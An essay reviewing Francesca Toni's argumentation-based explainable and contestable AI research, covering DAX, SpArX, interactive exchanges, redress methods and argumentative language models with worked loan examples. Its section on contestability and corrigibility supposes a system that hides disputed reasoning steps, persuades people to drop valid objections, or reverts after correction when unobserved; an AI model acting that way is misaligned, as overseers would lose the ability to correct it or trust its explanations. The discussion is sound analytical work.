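# Francesca Toni on transparency and explanation as tools for AI safety

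## How Toni came to treat explanations as arguments, up to 2023

Francesca Toni is Professor in Computational Logic at Imperial College London. She works on explainable AI (XAI), the study of methods for telling people why an AI system produced an output. She believes people can trust an AI system, and correct it when it goes wrong, only if it gives explanations that they can question and overturn. She proposes basing these explanations on computational argumentation, a branch of AI in which reasons for and against a conclusion are set out as a graph and weighed by a fixed rule. Her proposal is relevant to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, because a doctor or loan officer who cannot see why a system produced an output is less likely to notice when the output is wrong.

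Toni earned a degree in computing at Pisa in 1990 and a doctorate at Imperial in 1995, according to the Social Trends Institute's *Francesca Toni*. In a staff profile, also titled *Francesca Toni*, she recalls starting with abduction, or reasoning that forms a hypothesis to explain something, and then moving to argumentation. She leads Imperial's Computational Logic and Argumentation group and holds a Royal Academy of Engineering and JP Morgan research chair. She is also the founding leader of Imperial's Centre for Explainable AI, which Francesco Leofante now co-directs.

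### What a refused applicant can find out

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a neural network. The network consists of successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights fixed in training, adds up the results together with its own constant (its bias), and applies a simple function to the sum to get its activation. The network takes in an applicant's income, time in the current job and record of missed payments, and outputs "refuse". The black-box problem is that the bank can inspect every number in between, but none of them means anything to the applicant or the loan officer.

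XAI offers several kinds of explanation. Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to the result, perhaps −0.4 for two missed payments, −0.1 for a short time in the job and +0.2 for income. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods of this kind. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the outcome, such as one missed payment instead of two. A rule-based explanation states a condition that covers the case, for example that the system refuses anyone with two missed payments and less than a year in the job.

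An applicant may find any of these explanations useful, and the counterfactual even suggests what to do next. But they typically relate inputs to outputs without showing the steps between. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020), which Toni co-wrote, called such explanations "flat" and gave some evidence that the intermediate steps matter. The researchers took pairs of nearly identical inputs for which a network gave nearly identical outputs, for example a text and the same text translated into French and back. The activations inside the network still differed by 19 to 41 per cent on average, depending on the task. A model may therefore refuse two applicants with similar files after processing them differently, and a flat explanation would hide the difference.

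### Arguments, attacks and scores

In computational argumentation an argument need not be a paragraph of reasoning. It can be anything that stands in a relation of attack or support to something else. Take three arguments about the loan:

- A: the bank should refuse the loan.
- B: the applicant missed two payments last year.
- C: the bank's own software error caused those missed payments.

B supports A, and C attacks B. Each argument also has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its weight before attacks and support are counted. These scores might be 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.9 for C. This graph is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF ("bipolar" because it has both attack and support). A fixed rule then calculates each argument's strength, which is its score after attacks and support are counted. Nothing attacks C, so it stays at 0.9. Under one common rule, B falls from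 0.8 to 0.08, and A ends at 0.54 because B now gives it little support. Without C, A would have ended at 0.90.

Anyone who disagrees with the 0.54 can see what to challenge. The loan officer might deny C or add a fourth argument. This is the main reason Toni and co-authors think argumentation suits explanation. In *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) cite work in the social sciences that treats explaining as a form of arguing, in which one person offers a reason, another objects, and the first answers. They add the more technical reason that argumentation is flexible, since pixels, rules, past cases and parts of a network can all serve as arguments.

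The parallel with human conversation is limited, because we assume that a loan officer's stated reason played some part in the decision, but we can't assume the same of a graph drawn up afterwards to describe a neural network. The graph could show a persuasive debate about a decision that the network reached in some other way. The explanation therefore needs to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system actually reached its output. Čyras and colleagues distinguished complete translations of a system into an argument graph from approximate ones, and classed the existing translations of neural networks as approximate. PageRank, the formula that scores web pages by the links between them, has a complete translation, with pages as arguments and their scores as strengths.

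### The case for ADIX

In 2021 Toni began a five-year project, Argumentation-based Deep Interactive Explanations (ADIX), with a €2.5 million Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (Brogan, *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible*). Imperial College London lists the project as running to 2026. The grant text, published on the European Commission's research database CORDIS, contains the clearest early statement of her position.

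Toni argues there that most work on XAI has focused on "shallow, static explanations". By "shallow" she means what the 2020 paper called "flat", that the explanations give little idea of how the system obtained the output. They are static because the person gets one explanation and cannot respond to it. She also argues that opacity causes mistrust and raises doubts about whether AI systems comply with regulation and ethics, which holds AI back in fields such as healthcare and law. Her remedy is an explanation that people can question step by step, and their responses are used to refine the system's outputs.

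This case relies heavily on the claim about mistrust, which the grant text presents as "widely acknowledged" without arguing for it. People might instead trust opaque systems too much, and whether explanations raise trust at all is an experimental question. The point about correction does not depend on the claim about mistrust. If the refused applicant knows that the missed payments were the bank's mistake, a system that can take that fact into account is better than one that cannot, whatever the applicant feels about AI.

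ADIX has three parts. The first is to build argumentative abstractions, which are argument graphs that represent a model's inner workings. The second is to define interactive explanations, in which a person and a machine use such a graph to exchange questions and reasons over several turns. The third is to turn what people say into "wrappers", layers around a model that adjust its outputs without changing the model. A wrapper for the bank's network might store the applicant's correction about the missed payments and apply it to later cases.

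CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project up to September 2024, gives a sensible reason for not changing the model itself: the people who give feedback may be biased or mistaken, and an analyst can repair a wrapper more easily than the model. At that point the team was still developing the wrappers and had made the most progress on the first part.

### Neurons as arguments

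The groundwork for that first part predates the grant. Albini and colleagues named their method DAX, after the title of the 2020 paper. The user first chooses which neurons, or groups of neurons, will appear in the explanation. The method then turns them into arguments and links them in a graph by attack and support. Finally, it selects a small part of the graph and presents it in a form people can read.

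One of their examples was a network that sorts news articles into four topics. It takes in up to 150 words, passes them through 20 filters (groups of neurons that respond to short word patterns), and outputs a topic. To determine which arguments support or attack others, Albini and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique that works backwards from the output, dividing it among the neurons that contributed to it. A filter supports the topic if its share is positive and attacks it if its share is negative. The size of the share is the filter's strength as an argument. An argument's strength equals the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers.

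The graph for one article classified as "Business" had 73 arguments, too many for most readers. DAX therefore showed only the three strongest supporters and the three strongest attackers, and drew each filter as a cloud of the phrases that most activate it. The cut was far larger for images. The full graph for one photograph had about 1.5 million arguments, and DAX showed the reader 8 of the network's 512 final filters.

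Albini and colleagues proposed a test, which they called deep-fidelity, of whether the graphs reflected the network. If two inputs are similar, and the network handles them similarly both internally and in its output, their explanations should be similar too. When they restricted the comparison to pairs with similar inner activations, the difference between the explanations shrank by 32 to 56 per cent. This is a fairly mild check on consistency, because the strengths in the graphs come from the network's own activations and relevance scores. It would be surprising if similar activations did not produce similar explanations.

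They also tried the news explanations on 72 people recruited online, most of whom had no expertise in machine learning. When participants saw a filter's word cloud, they chose a topic that the filter strongly supported in over 97 per cent of answers. They correctly picked which of four phrases matched a cloud 65.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. They also rated DAX as giving more insight into the network than LIME or SHAP. The test used only articles that the network had classified correctly and with more than 95 per cent confidence, because a confusing explanation of a doubtful output might result from a flaw in the network rather than in the explanation method. This restriction left out the cases in which a person would most need to spot an error.

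### Merging neurons in SpArX

DAX shows only the strongest arguments. *SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) instead shrinks the network itself before translating it. It applies to multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network in which each layer feeds only the next.

Nico Potyka had already shown in 2021 that these networks can be translated exactly into graphs of arguments. Each neuron becomes an argument. Each connection keeps its weight and becomes a support if the weight is positive or an attack if it is negative. The neuron's bias determines the argument's base score, which is the activation the neuron would have with no input from the previous layer. The neuron's final activation becomes the argument's strength. The translation loses no information, but the graph is no easier to understand because it is as large and dense as the network.

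SpArX reduces the number of arguments by grouping neurons in the same layer that behave alike across the data and treating each group as one argument. It averages the biases and incoming weights of the neurons in a group, and adds up their outgoing weights. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 0.6 and feed the same output with weights 2 and 3. Together they send 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0. A merged neuron with an outgoing weight of 5 sends the same total, 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. If the activations are instead 0.5 and 0.7, the true total is 3.1 and the merged neuron sends about 3.0. This error grows as the neurons become less alike. SpArX can group neurons for a whole dataset or for one case. When it does so for one case, examples close to that case count for more.

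In the loan example, someone judged C to be worth 0.9, but in SpArX the base score is a by-product of training, so "argument" no longer means quite the same thing. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, an independent attempt to improve on SpArX, note that a base score is supposed to express how strong an argument is beforehand, and that nothing in a neural network corresponds to that. The graph redescribes the network in the vocabulary of debate, and a person still has to work out what each cluster of neurons represents.

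### Does the small graph leave out what matters?

The merged graph may be easy to read because merging has removed the awkward parts, so two measures are used to check how closely it matches the original network. Input-output unfaithfulness is the sum, over a dataset, of the squared differences between the two networks' outputs. Structural unfaithfulness is the same kind of sum for the differences between each original neuron's activation and that of the cluster that replaced it. Both are zero when the match is perfect. They have to be weighed against how much the reader must take in, which is measured by multiplying together the number of clusters in each hidden layer. Two hidden layers of 50 neurons give 2,500, and merging each layer down to 10 clusters reduces this to 100.

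Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni found SpArX more faithful than existing methods, including LIME. Kim and Lee's figures for networks trained to diagnose breast cancer show that a merged network can reproduce the original's outputs almost perfectly while matching its inner workings much less closely. With five layers of 100 neurons, SpArX's merging had an input-output unfaithfulness of 0.1811 and a structural unfaithfulness of 1.4727. With 500 neurons per layer, the first figure fell to 0.0014, but the second fell only to 0.3335.

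Kim and Lee blame errors that build up from layer to layer, because SpArX groups each layer by the original network's activations and ignores errors already introduced in earlier layers. Their own version recalculates after every layer. In a network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, this cut the input-output figure by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0104, and the structural figure by 6 per cent. The gains are modest, and the total error in their tables does not grow steadily with depth.

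Toni's own group put merging to a harder test in 2025. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, including Toni and Potyka, warned that merging might distort explanations and mislead people who rely on them, for instance to choose a medical treatment. Using four standard datasets, they scored every argument, and separately every attack and support, for its influence on the output, then checked whether the scores held after merging. The table gives the share of the ten most influential items that stayed in the top ten after merging removed 20 per cent of the neurons, and after it removed 80 per cent.

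| Dataset | Arguments, 20% | Arguments, 80% | Attacks and supports, 20% | Attacks and supports, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that the scores of arguments are well preserved but those of attacks and supports are not. This seems a little generous about the arguments. At 80 per cent, about four of the ten most influential arguments drop out of the top ten in three of the datasets, although the overall ordering holds up better, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.99. Peacock and colleagues also averaged the original scores within each cluster before comparing them. In their own illustration, a neuron that counts for the output (+1) and one that counts against it (−2) become a single cluster at −0.5,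 so the loss of the supporter isn't counted. The share of arguments that stay in the top ten sometimes rises with heavier merging, probably because a smaller graph has fewer candidates.

The second half is more damaging. On average, an attack or support moved by about 30 per cent in the rankings, even under light merging. If that means 30 per cent of the length of the list, it is close to the 33 per cent expected from shuffling the list at random. This is hard to reconcile with the rank correlations for the same scores, which were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, and Peacock and colleagues do not fully explain the discrepancy. They also had to use very small networks for this part, with at most ten neurons in a layer, because the scores take so long to compute.

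Still, if the result stands, it weakens the method where it was supposed to be strongest. Feature attribution can already identify which inputs mattered. A deep explanation adds an account of how they mattered, which an argument graph gives through its attacks and supports. The measurements therefore answer the objection reasonably well when the question is which parts of a network matter, but poorly when it is how those parts act on one another. They also don't extend to very large networks. Kim and Lee leave networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, for future work, and practically all current language models contain such connections.

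Researchers have studied the readability of argumentative explanations less than their faithfulness. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni did not test their graphs on people. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), a survey of the wider field, described argumentation-based XAI as in its early stages and listed presenting it in a way people can understand as a key challenge.

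Peacock and colleagues also tested whether the merged graph could be used to change an output as well as explain it. They calculated what weights its attacks and supports would need for the output to reach a chosen strength, then divided each new weight equally among the original connections that had been merged. The original network's output moved in the right direction in roughly 80 to 99 per cent of cases but reached the chosen strength in only 2 to 21 per cent. They suspect that dividing the weights equally caused the shortfall.

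## From explaining decisions to contesting them, 2023 to 2024

A refused loan applicant can only read a graph of the network, even if the graph is faithful. The second part of the ADIX project aims to let people respond. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) describes how such a conversation might work. The machine and the person each hold a private QBAF about the same question and calculate a verdict from it. If their verdicts differ, the two take turns adding attacks and supports to a shared graph. Each copies the other's contributions into its own graph but assigns them its own base scores. The exchange ends when the verdicts agree or neither side has anything to add.

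### A worked exchange

Rago and colleagues label the arguments in their example with letters. The table keeps their scores but adds wording about a loan to make the example easier to follow. A dash means the side does not know the argument at the start.

| Argument | Role | Machine's base score | Applicant's base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank should approve the loan | question in dispute | 0.7 | 0.6 |
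| The applicant's income is unstable | attacks approval | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The applicant has savings | supports approval | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The applicant changed jobs twice | supports "unstable income" | 0.6 | – |
| The applicant has a permanent contract | attacks "unstable income" | – | 0.6 |
| The savings cover a year of repayments | supports "savings" | – | 0.5 |

Both sides use the DF-QuAD rule, which also produced the scores in the earlier loan example. If an argument's supporters outweigh its attackers by d, its base score v rises to v + (1 − v)d. If the attackers outweigh the supporters by d, it falls to v − vd. For the machine, the job changes raise the score for "unstable income" to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. This is 0.52 more than the score for savings, so the score for approval falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.336. The applicant's score for approval is 0.712. A score above 0.5 favours approval,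 so the machine and the applicant disagree.

The machine first presents the unstable income as an argument, and the applicant responds with the savings. Neither verdict changes, because both already reflected both arguments. The machine then presents the job changes. The applicant considers this a weak argument and gives it a base score of 0.2, so the applicant's verdict falls only to 0.648. With a base score of 1, the verdict would have fallen to 0.432 and the applicant would have accepted the refusal.

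The applicant's strongest remaining argument is the permanent contract, but if the machine gives it a strength of 0.6, the machine's verdict rises only to 0.42, which is still a refusal. The size of the savings is a weaker argument, at 0.5, but it raises "savings" from 0.4 to 0.7 and the machine's verdict to 0.546, which is an approval, so the exchange ends. Choosing a good argument therefore depends on where the argument connects to the graph as well as how strong it is.

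Rago and colleagues tested these exchanges only in simulation, using randomly generated graphs to represent both the machine and the person. They ran 1,000 exchanges for each setting. When the machine gave up to four arguments at once and the simulated person gave none, as with most existing explanations, 8.6 per cent of disagreements ended in agreement. When the two took turns, this rose to 18.8 per cent. Part of the gain came from the machine giving more arguments, since the rate was 11.9 per cent when they took turns but the machine was limited to four.

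The larger gains came from letting the machine learn from the person. A machine that gave the person's arguments a base score of 0.5 reached agreement 42.2 per cent of the time, and one that gave them the maximum score of 1 did so 55.5 per cent of the time. However, with the maximum score, the machine's original view prevailed in only 20 per cent of agreements, compared with 79 per cent when it learned nothing. The simulations don't specify who was right, so they don't show whether the machine was correcting its mistakes or giving in. They also assume that both sides are honest and agree on which arguments attack or support which.

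### Five parts and three targets

In 2024 Toni's group turned from reaching agreement to correcting mistakes. In the position paper *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), Toni and 12 other members of the group argued that AI systems should be contestable. A person or another system can dispute a contestable system's output on stated grounds and get it corrected if the grounds hold. In a talk in Rome that June, Toni (2024) argued that most current AI is static, and that making it contestable "will require a radical rethinking".

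The position paper divides the task into five parts:

- a model, which turns an input into an output
- an explanation method, which tells the contester how or why the model did so
- a redress method, which changes the system when a challenge succeeds
- a "ground generator" on the contester's side, which produces the reasons for the challenge
- a means of interaction, in ordinary language or a formal code, through which the two sides exchange all this.

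A contester can target a single output, the reasoning that led to that output, or the whole model. Leofante and colleagues illustrate this with a bank whose model consists of three rules:

1. Anyone who is employed and has had no career breaks is continuously employed.
2. Approve the loan if the applicant is continuously employed.
3. Refuse the loan if the applicant is not continuously employed.

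Suppose an applicant has a job but once took a career break for parental leave. The first rule does not cover this person, so the third rule produces a refusal. The applicant can contest the output by objecting to the refusal, which requires no explanation. To contest the reasoning, the applicant would argue that the first and third rules treat this case wrongly because parental leave is not a gap in employment. A bank manager or regulator could contest the whole model without any particular applicant in mind, because the first rule's definition disadvantages everyone who takes leave. Redress might involve adding an exception to the first rule for parental leave or training.

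### Why the rule gives better grounds than the feature

A feature attribution would correctly show this applicant that the career break counted heavily against the loan, but the applicant can't deny having taken the break. The rules also show that the model treats any break as an interruption of employment, whatever the reason. The applicant can dispute that specific claim, and the bank can see where to put the exception.

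A counterfactual explanation is even less useful here. It would show that the model would have approved the loan without the career break, which the applicant cannot undo. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains the problem by distinguishing contestability from recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and wants to know how to get a different one, while someone contesting it thinks it was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a similarly demanding standard, requiring information that a layperson can use as compelling evidence for revoking a past decision.

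The example overstates the contrast between feature and rule, since an applicant who knew only that the break had counted could still complain of discrimination. Leofante and colleagues claim only that the rules give a more powerful objection, which seems right. The harder problem is obtaining the rules. In a neural network, "continuously employed" might be a pattern spread over hidden neurons, and the applicant would need a mechanistic explanation, one that describes the steps inside the model. The paper lists DAX and SpArX as methods that provide this. But the group later found in its own tests that merging neurons, as SpArX does, badly scrambles the ranking of attacks and supports. The parental-leave applicant is disputing a link of this kind, between taking a break and not being continuously employed.

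### What the law asks for

Leofante and colleagues also argue that law and policy already call for contestability, citing four texts as they stood in 2024. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions about them. Principle 1.3 of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, calls for plain information about the factors and logic behind an AI system's outcome, so that people harmed by the system can challenge that outcome. The technology policy council of the ACM, a professional body for computing, lists "Contestability and Auditability" among its nine principles for responsible algorithmic systems. The UK government's white paper on AI regulation includes a principle of contestability and redress, and calls for guidance on the formal routes that regulators already offer.

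Of the four, only the GDPR provision is binding law. Researchers still treated it as central in 2026, when *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* cited a description of contestability as the "backbone" of Article 22. The paper adds that contestability is one of eight principles in Australia's AI Ethics Framework.

These texts support the position paper's goal better than its method. A person exercises the GDPR right against the organisation responsible for the decision, and the organisation can respond by having an employee review the file. The provision does not require the AI system to weigh objections, let alone to use computational argumentation. The case for building contestability into the system has to rest on practical advantages, such as speed or applying one person's successful objection to everyone in the same position.

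### Redress by switching off neurons

Toni had worked on a form of redress before the position paper. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people inspect a text classifier and switch off the parts they judged irrelevant or harmful. The classifier had 30 features, each the output of one filter, and FIND showed each feature as a cloud of phrases, as DAX does. Ten crowd workers then chose which category the cloud fitted. If the majority did not choose the category the network used the feature for, FIND switched the feature off by setting its outgoing weights to zero, and retrained the final layer on the original data.

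In one experiment, the classifier labelled short biographies as describing either a surgeon or a nurse. Such classifiers often learn to use gender as a clue and misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. On average, about 11 of the 30 features were switched off based on the workers' answers. The gap between the groups in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the gap in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. Some remaining features responded to phrases that mixed gender with occupation, such as "she supervises nursing students". One annotator reviewed the word clouds again and switched off every feature with prominent gendered terms. This reduced the bias further, while the classifier's overall score (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

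The same procedure was less successful on a classifier for abusive language, which tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. Switching off the 12 features identified from the workers' answers increased this gender bias on both the original dataset and a second one. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. Switching off 18 features under the annotator's stricter policy mostly reduced the bias, but lowered macro F1 by 4 per cent on the first dataset and 1 per cent on the second.

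FIND changes the whole model in response to human objections, so this failure bears directly on contestability. The workers had clear instructions not to treat gendered words as evidence for either category, yet their answers made the model less fair. A redress method therefore needs a check that the change fixes the intended problem. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also note that human effort grows with the number of features. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, already had 768 features before its final layer.

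### Calculating what would have to change

Toni and co-authors have since developed algorithms that search for the changes needed to reverse a result. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents one for graphs in which each attack or support has a weight between 0 and 1. The algorithm changes each weight slightly, measures how far the disputed argument's strength moves, then adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

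The algorithm reached its target in every randomly generated graph they tried, occasionally after a restart. But in the main experiment they set the target halfway between the lowest and highest strengths the graph could produce, so a solution always existed. A real user may want a strength the graph can't produce. In their example, a user wants to lower a film's rating from 0.827 to 0.3, but the strengths they report imply that no choice of weights could bring it below about 0.78, because the film has a high base score and its only direct attacker has a strength of 0.02.

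Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, change base scores instead. In their credit example, a bank rejects an application because the argument for rejection ends up stronger than the argument for acceptance. Their method looks for the smallest change to the base scores that would reverse that order. The user specifies which arguments' scores may change, and Kampik and colleagues prove that no solution exists if none of these arguments has a path to either the argument for rejection or the argument for acceptance. Their search almost always succeeded when it could change every score, but less often when it could change only some.

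Changing every score makes the task too easy. Kampik and colleagues note that one can always set the scores of the conclusions directly and reduce everything else to zero, which would approve the loan by discarding all the reasons for and against it. Both algorithms compute how to get a desired result without assessing whether the person deserves it. Lowering the score of "missed two payments" leads to approval whether or not the bank's software caused the missed payments. A contestable system would still have to judge the applicant's grounds before making the change.

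In *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery*, Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026) tie redress more closely to reasons. Causal discovery uses data to work out what causes what, often by testing which variables are statistically independent. With limited data, the tests can contradict each other. In one example, the tests indicate that education and occupation are related, that they are unrelated once income is taken into account, and that income and occupation are unrelated. These results can't all be correct, because income can't account for the link between education and occupation if it is unrelated to occupation.

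The group's earlier method discarded the weakest test results until the rest were consistent. In this example it kept nine of 14 results, two of them false, and produced a causal graph with one correct arrow and two wrong ones. The new method gives each result a weight and resolves the conflicts by removing the set of results with the lowest total weight. It also shows which conflict each discarded result was involved in. A user who disagrees can require the method to keep a result, or raise that result's weight, and run it again. Russo and colleagues prove that every graph the method returns is consistent with the results it keeps. They do not claim that it will find the true causal graph, and a user who insists on a false result can get a consistent but wrong one.

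None of this is yet a system the loan applicant could use. In 2024 Leofante and colleagues acknowledged that "considerable engineering work" was needed to combine the existing pieces into complete contestable systems. A change calculated on a graph also has to work in the model behind the graph, and in the group's tests on merged networks such changes usually missed their target. Yin and colleagues left real applications and user studies for future work.

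*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) comes closer to a complete system. It provides a way to contest AI-generated descriptions of data and uses a QBAF to score the arguments. But its worked example is synthetic, and in the reference implementation the agent that writes an argument also sets its base score. An argument with no attackers or supporters gets a final score between 0.50 and 0.73, so even one with a base score of 0 carries some weight.

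### Contestability and corrigibility

The position paper briefly compares contestability with corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction by the people overseeing it. Leofante and colleagues grant that corrigibility can be seen as a way for people to contest decisions, but they consider its focus narrow because it deals with systems that pursue rewards and may have incentives to manipulate users, ignore instructions or disempower people. The paper cites Toni's own 2022 work with Ward and Belardinelli on manipulation.

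They are right that contestability applies to more systems. The bank's three rules have no goals and would not resist an exception for parental leave, but the applicant still has good reason to contest them. However, the position paper gives the contested system a redress method and assumes that the method will work when a challenge succeeds. Corrigibility research does not make that assumption. A system with an incentive to avoid correction could give an explanation that hides the disputed step, or choose arguments that persuade the person to drop a valid objection. It could also accept a correction and then behave as before when nobody is checking. The 2023 exchanges do not protect against this, because they assume honest participants.

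Engineers can avoid part of the problem by keeping redress out of the system's control. FIND changes the weights directly, and an ADIX wrapper adjusts the output from outside the model. This is probably enough for a loan classifier, but it is less reassuring for an AI agent that acts over long periods and could work around a correction to any single output. For such agents, contestability depends on solving at least part of the corrigibility problem. Corrigibility alone would not be enough for the applicant, because a system that accepts every correction from the bank will keep refusing parents for as long as the bank wants it to.

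## Language models that argue for and against a claim, 2024 to 2026

A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can give reasons in plain language and respond to objections. Suppose the bank uses one to decide on loans, and it outputs a refusal that cites two missed payments. The applicant replies that the bank's own software caused them, and the model changes its output to an approval. Toni and co-authors think this exchange, which uses no argument graph, falls short of contestability even though the objection changed the decision. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*.

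The model might have refused the applicant because of their postcode and still produced a paragraph about missed payments. Many models write out steps of reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before an answer. They produce both the steps and the answer by predicting the next word, which doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the steps. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues in which chains of thought left out factors that had affected the answers.

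The applicant's success is no more dependable, because a model's output is partly random and the same objection could fail on a second attempt or in slightly different words. In an extended version of the 2025 paper, Freedman and colleagues report that Mixtral, an openly available model, correctly judged 81.5 per cent of 200 claims with one wording of a true-or-false question and 67 per cent with another.

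### How an ArgLLM reaches a verdict

In an argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, the language model supplies the arguments but a fixed formula computes the verdict. Freedman and colleagues tried the method on claim verification, the task of deciding whether a statement is true. It has three steps:

1. The model writes one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. In a deeper version, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two arguments.
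2. A second prompt asks the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each argument makes a compelling case. The answer becomes the argument's base score. The claim's own base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence in the claim.
3. The DF-QuAD formula computes the claim's strength. Above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

DF-QuAD starts by combining the arguments on each side. If the attackers have strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the combined attack is

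A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

The combined support S comes from the supporting arguments in the same way, and a side with no arguments counts as 0. As in the earlier loan exchange, the claim's score then moves from its base score v, rising to v + (1 − v)(S − A) if S is larger or falling to v − v(A − S) if A is larger.

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with a supporter at 0.85 and an attacker at 0.70. The support exceeds the attack by 0.15, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 and the verdict is "true". If a user adds a second attacker at 0.60, the combined attack becomes 1 − 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.88, which exceeds the support by 0.03. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.485, and the verdict changes to "false".

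Freedman and colleagues use the scores 0.85 and 0.70 in an illustration, but they report a final value of 0.75 instead of 0.575. DF-QuAD would give 0.75 if the claim started at about 0.71. From that starting point, the user's second attacker would leave the claim well above 0.5, so the objection would fail. Whether an objection succeeds can therefore depend on how likely the model rated the claim before considering any arguments.

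### Accuracy with and without the arguments

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim calls for several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams. They compared four versions of the method (one or two layers of arguments, and either kind of base score for the claim) with three simpler approaches: asking the model for a verdict, asking it for a confidence score, and chain-of-thought. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for some of the models. The ArgLLM results in it use one layer of arguments.

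| Dataset and model | Direct question | Confidence score | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, Mixtral | 77 | 77 | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| StrategyClaim, Mixtral | 68 | 67 | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 74 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| MedClaim, Mixtral | 60 | 62 | 61 | 59 | 61 |
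| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 71 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85 | 82 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

The other models were Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to what the method could do today. Adding a second layer of arguments never changed accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought while also giving faithful explanations. This is true of the version in the last column, but its results differ from those in the "confidence score" column by at most 4 points across all 22 combinations of model and dataset, and the differences average out to nearly zero. Accuracy is usually lower when the claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments alone determine the verdict.

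Much of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's initial confidence in the claim. If that confidence is 0.9, the attacking arguments have to outweigh the supporting ones by about 0.44 to change the verdict. The graph shows the 0.9, but none of its arguments explain it.

### What the graph leaves unexplained

Freedman and colleagues compare the graph to a decision tree, a model whose explicit rules explain its output. The comparison holds for the final step, because anyone with the graph and a calculator can reproduce the verdict, which is impossible with a chain of thought. But unlike a decision tree, the graph doesn't contain everything that determines the output, because an ArgLLM's verdict also depends on how the language model produced the arguments and scores. When there is one argument on each side and the claim starts at 0.5, the formula does little more than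 show which argument the model scored higher. Finding out why the model scored that argument higher would take a mechanistic explanation of the model.

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, found a flaw in the original method. Even when requesting an attack on a claim, the prompt told the model to write an argument only if there was some chance that the claim was true. As a result, the model sometimes wrote no attack on a claim it rated as false, where a strong attack should have been available. The graph would still have matched the formula's calculation perfectly, and a reader could not have told that a badly worded prompt had caused the gap. Fixing the prompt changed GPT-4o mini's accuracy by at most about 2 points.

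Zhou and colleagues mainly investigated whether any method scores arguments better than asking the model to score them. They tried three alternatives, which generate ten samples and infer confidence from how closely the samples agree in meaning. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings, asking the model gave the highest accuracy in 25 and was never significantly worse than the best method. However, the researchers ran each test only once and used small models. They also had to convert the alternatives' results to a scale from 0 to 1, which they think probably disadvantaged those methods.

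This is evidence that the scores help produce correct verdicts, but it doesn't show that any particular score is justified. Freedman and colleagues reply that people would disagree widely about the strength of a single argument, so the accuracy of the verdicts is a more practical test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design a scoring method that favours an agenda and present the resulting graphs as neutral. They say anyone who presents an ArgLLM's output must disclose how it scored the arguments.

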